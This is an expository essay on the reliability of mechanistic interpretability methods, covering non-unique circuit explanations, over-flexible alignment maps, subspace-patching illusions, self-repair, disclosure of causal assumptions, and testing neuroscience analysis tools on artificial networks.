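In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for circuits, or parts that might do the task.

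"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once" reports 85 different circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, in which every unit acts as some logic gate. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. Most of these explanations contradict one another about which steps the network computes or where it computes them.

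For example, a network could have two routes to its output that each test whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first route checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The second checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Each route adds 0.6 when its condition holds, and the network answers 1 if the total exceeds 0.5, so either route alone gives the right answer for every input. A researcher who tests circuits in isolation will find two that give perfect results using different steps.

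Causal scrubbing would reject the claim that only the first route matters. It would feed the second route random inputs, and that route would wrongly add 0.6 in half of the cases where the right answer is 0. The network would then be wrong a quarter of the time. Checking what the excluded parts do rules out some false explanations. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) has separate statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether the circuit is minimal.

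Stricter tests don't guarantee a single explanation, however, since all 159 matches had perfect interchange accuracy. Choosing the simplest explanation did not leave just one in these experiments either. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

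Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that does this well, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. But the choice matters to anyone who needs to repair a network, because explanations that place the same step in different units imply different repairs. It is unclear how far the results apply to large language models, which have very different architectures and do far more varied tasks. Méloux and colleagues reasonably answer that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should show why.

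### Alignment maps that do the work

The previous section mentioned a proof that methods of this kind can succeed on random networks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove more precisely that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, *any* algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of *any* network that solves it, at least for swaps of values that real inputs produce. They assume that

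- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are,
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer,
- every layer can produce every possible output,
- the network has enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm, and
- the network solves the task.

In the network that adds three numbers, each input produces its own pattern of activations, so a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the pattern, compute S, and after the swap return a pattern that makes the network output 14. This works even if the network itself never computes S, because the map does.

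Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models. The models' task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and uses it to pick one. With non-linear maps, models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy, although they couldn't do the task at all. So in practice, a match doesn't require even the last assumption.

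A perfect score is therefore almost no evidence for an explanation when the map is unrestricted. But the result did depend on how powerful the map was. In a separate task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, one algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy even with a non-linear map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small.

Allowing only linear maps can make the test more useful. With a linear map, the largest language model came close to a perfect match only once it was fully trained, and the accuracy of the match rose with the model's performance on the task, as it should in a useful test. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes do not. Researchers may therefore miss a true explanation if they allow only linear maps, but will accept false ones if they allow any map. Sutter and colleagues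 point out that researchers never resolved the same tradeoff for flexible probes. As with probes, it is at least useful to run the same search on random copies of the network.

### Activations that never normally occur

Linear maps have a different problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap along a single direction can produce the predicted output by a route that the network doesn't normally use.

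Suppose two units have activations x and y. Activation x is +1 for the first kind of prompt and −1 for the second, but no later unit depends on it. Activation y is 0 for both kinds, though later units would respond if it changed. A researcher takes a prompt of the second kind, with activations (−1, 0), and swaps in a value from a prompt of the first kind, with activations (1, 0).

Swapping x gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the output because nothing depends on x. Swapping y also has no effect, because 0 replaces 0. But the researcher can also swap along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The amounts of v in the two patterns are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so the swap adds √2 × v = (1, 1) and produces

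(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

Now y is 1, a value it never has in ordinary use, and the output may change just as the explanation predicts. The diagonal carries information only because of x and affects the output only because of y. In the undisturbed network, neither unit passes that information to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model that was completing sentences about two people. It seemed to encode the position of a name, although it lay in a layer that earlier research had found to contribute very little to the task. They found the same effect in experiments on factual recall. This could explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact by changing weights where the model does not seem to store it.

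Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argue that the explanations their own method finds are still useful for prediction and control.

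The diagonal direction does let a researcher control the output, but that doesn't mean the network normally uses it. Makelov and colleagues don't reject swaps along directions. In the same model, they found a direction that does seem to carry the position of a name, and they supported this with further experiments on how the model uses it. In the two-unit example, measuring y over ordinary prompts would expose the problem, because y would never reach 1.

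Setting a component to zero, or to its average, can give it a value it never normally has. Partly to avoid this, Redwood Research chose to use only activations from real inputs as replacements in causal scrubbing. However, two activations that each occur naturally may never occur together, so the method reduces the problem without removing it.

### Components that take over

Removing a component can also make it look less important than it is. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who showed that when researchers remove one component of a language model, later components that are normally inactive can take over. This is often called self-repair.

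Suppose component A adds 3 to the score for the right answer and component B normally adds nothing. When a researcher removes A, B adds 2.5 during the same calculation, without any learning. The score falls by only 0.5, so A looks unimportant, as a redundant part of a brain can.

This is easier to deal with in an artificial network because the researcher can hold B at its normal value while removing A. The score then falls by the full 3. Both results are correct. A normally contributes 3 directly, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5 when B is free to compensate. The result also depends on how A is removed. If B responds only when A's activation is close to zero, setting A to zero will trigger the repair, but replacing A's activation with one from another input may not.

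### Stating the assumptions

Each of these tests depends on assumptions, such as that the alignment map isn't itself performing the computation attributed to the network, or that a swap doesn't activate a pathway that is normally inactive. Economists normally state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that interpretability researchers should do the same.

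In May 2026 Lin and Liu reported an audit of ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probes. None had a section on the assumptions that would justify its causal claims. Six discussed some of them and four stated none. Five papers treated a measure of success, such as how well a circuit reproduced a behaviour, as enough to establish the mechanism, and another three partly did so. Lin and Liu would have wanted the best-known study of the two-names task to state explicitly that the circuit included every route, that swapping activations did not open new ones, and that the chosen measure captured the behaviour.

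The audit is limited evidence about the field. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. Requiring a dedicated section is also demanding, since a paper can discuss its assumptions well without one. Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no such section, but the two coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they could hardly have known whether the main text contained one. The coders agreed on how to classify the disclosure of assumptions in only 57% of cases.

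The recommendation doesn't depend on these numbers, however. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, which found that about a third of the features in a large sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Earlier researchers had assumed that such features were the network's basic units, and if they had stated this assumption, others would have known what to test.

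### Testing neuroscience's tools on artificial networks

Interpretability researchers took the idea of a circuit from neuroscience, along with the practice of removing parts to see what fails. Méloux and colleagues describe a framework by Vilas and colleagues, based on lessons from cognitive neuroscience, in which an explanation becomes trustworthy by passing several kinds of test. Neuroscientists, in turn, use trained networks as models of the brain, and such networks have predicted activity in the primate visual cortex.

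Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes that neuroscientists also test their methods of analysis on artificial networks. They would apply a method to a trained network, form a hypothesis about how the network works, and test it by intervening. If a method repeatedly led to hypotheses that failed, neuroscientists would have reason to doubt the conclusions about brains they had drawn using it. Lindsay prefers networks to the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, because the networks' units, like neurons, combine many weighted inputs and learn to do a task.

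Nobody knows how a trained network works, so there is no answer to check a hypothesis against. This might seem like a drawback, but Lindsay considers it an advantage, because researchers who know the answer in advance may steer the analysis towards it. Without a known answer, researchers have to judge a hypothesis by interventions, and the results on XOR and alignment maps show that passing one kind of intervention isn't enough to establish that it's right.

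Some studies of this kind already exist. Lindsay reports that in artificial networks, a unit's selectivity for one stimulus matters far less to performance than neuroscientists' assumptions implied, and can even be associated with worse performance. For decades, they assumed that a cell that responds strongly to one stimulus is important for processing it.

The two kinds of system still offer very different conditions for an experiment.

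| | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Every neuron in a worm, but a small fraction in a mammal | Every unit |
| Intervening | Often affects many cells, or adds to their usual input | Sets any activation to any value |
| Repeating a trial | The animal may have learned, tired or adapted | The researcher restores the same starting state |
| Copying the system | No two animals are identical | Unlimited exact copies |

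The ability to copy and reset a network exactly matters most when testing a whole explanation. Causal scrubbing needs thousands of runs in which only the chosen activations differ. In the experiments on area LIP, monkeys overcame the effect of silencing within a few hundred trials, so even a perfect tool for setting neurons would not have allowed thousands of repetitions on an unchanged brain. Interchange interventions would be even harder in a brain, because an experimenter would have to record a complete pattern of activity in one trial and impose it in another without disturbing anything else.

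A method's failure on an artificial network is more informative than its success. If a method gives the wrong answer when every unit is visible and the network does not adapt, it is unlikely to do better in a brain unless it relies on some property that the network lacks. A method that works under those conditions may still fail in a brain when only a few hundred cells are recorded. Researchers could make the test more realistic by hiding most of the units, adding noise, and letting the network keep learning between interventions.
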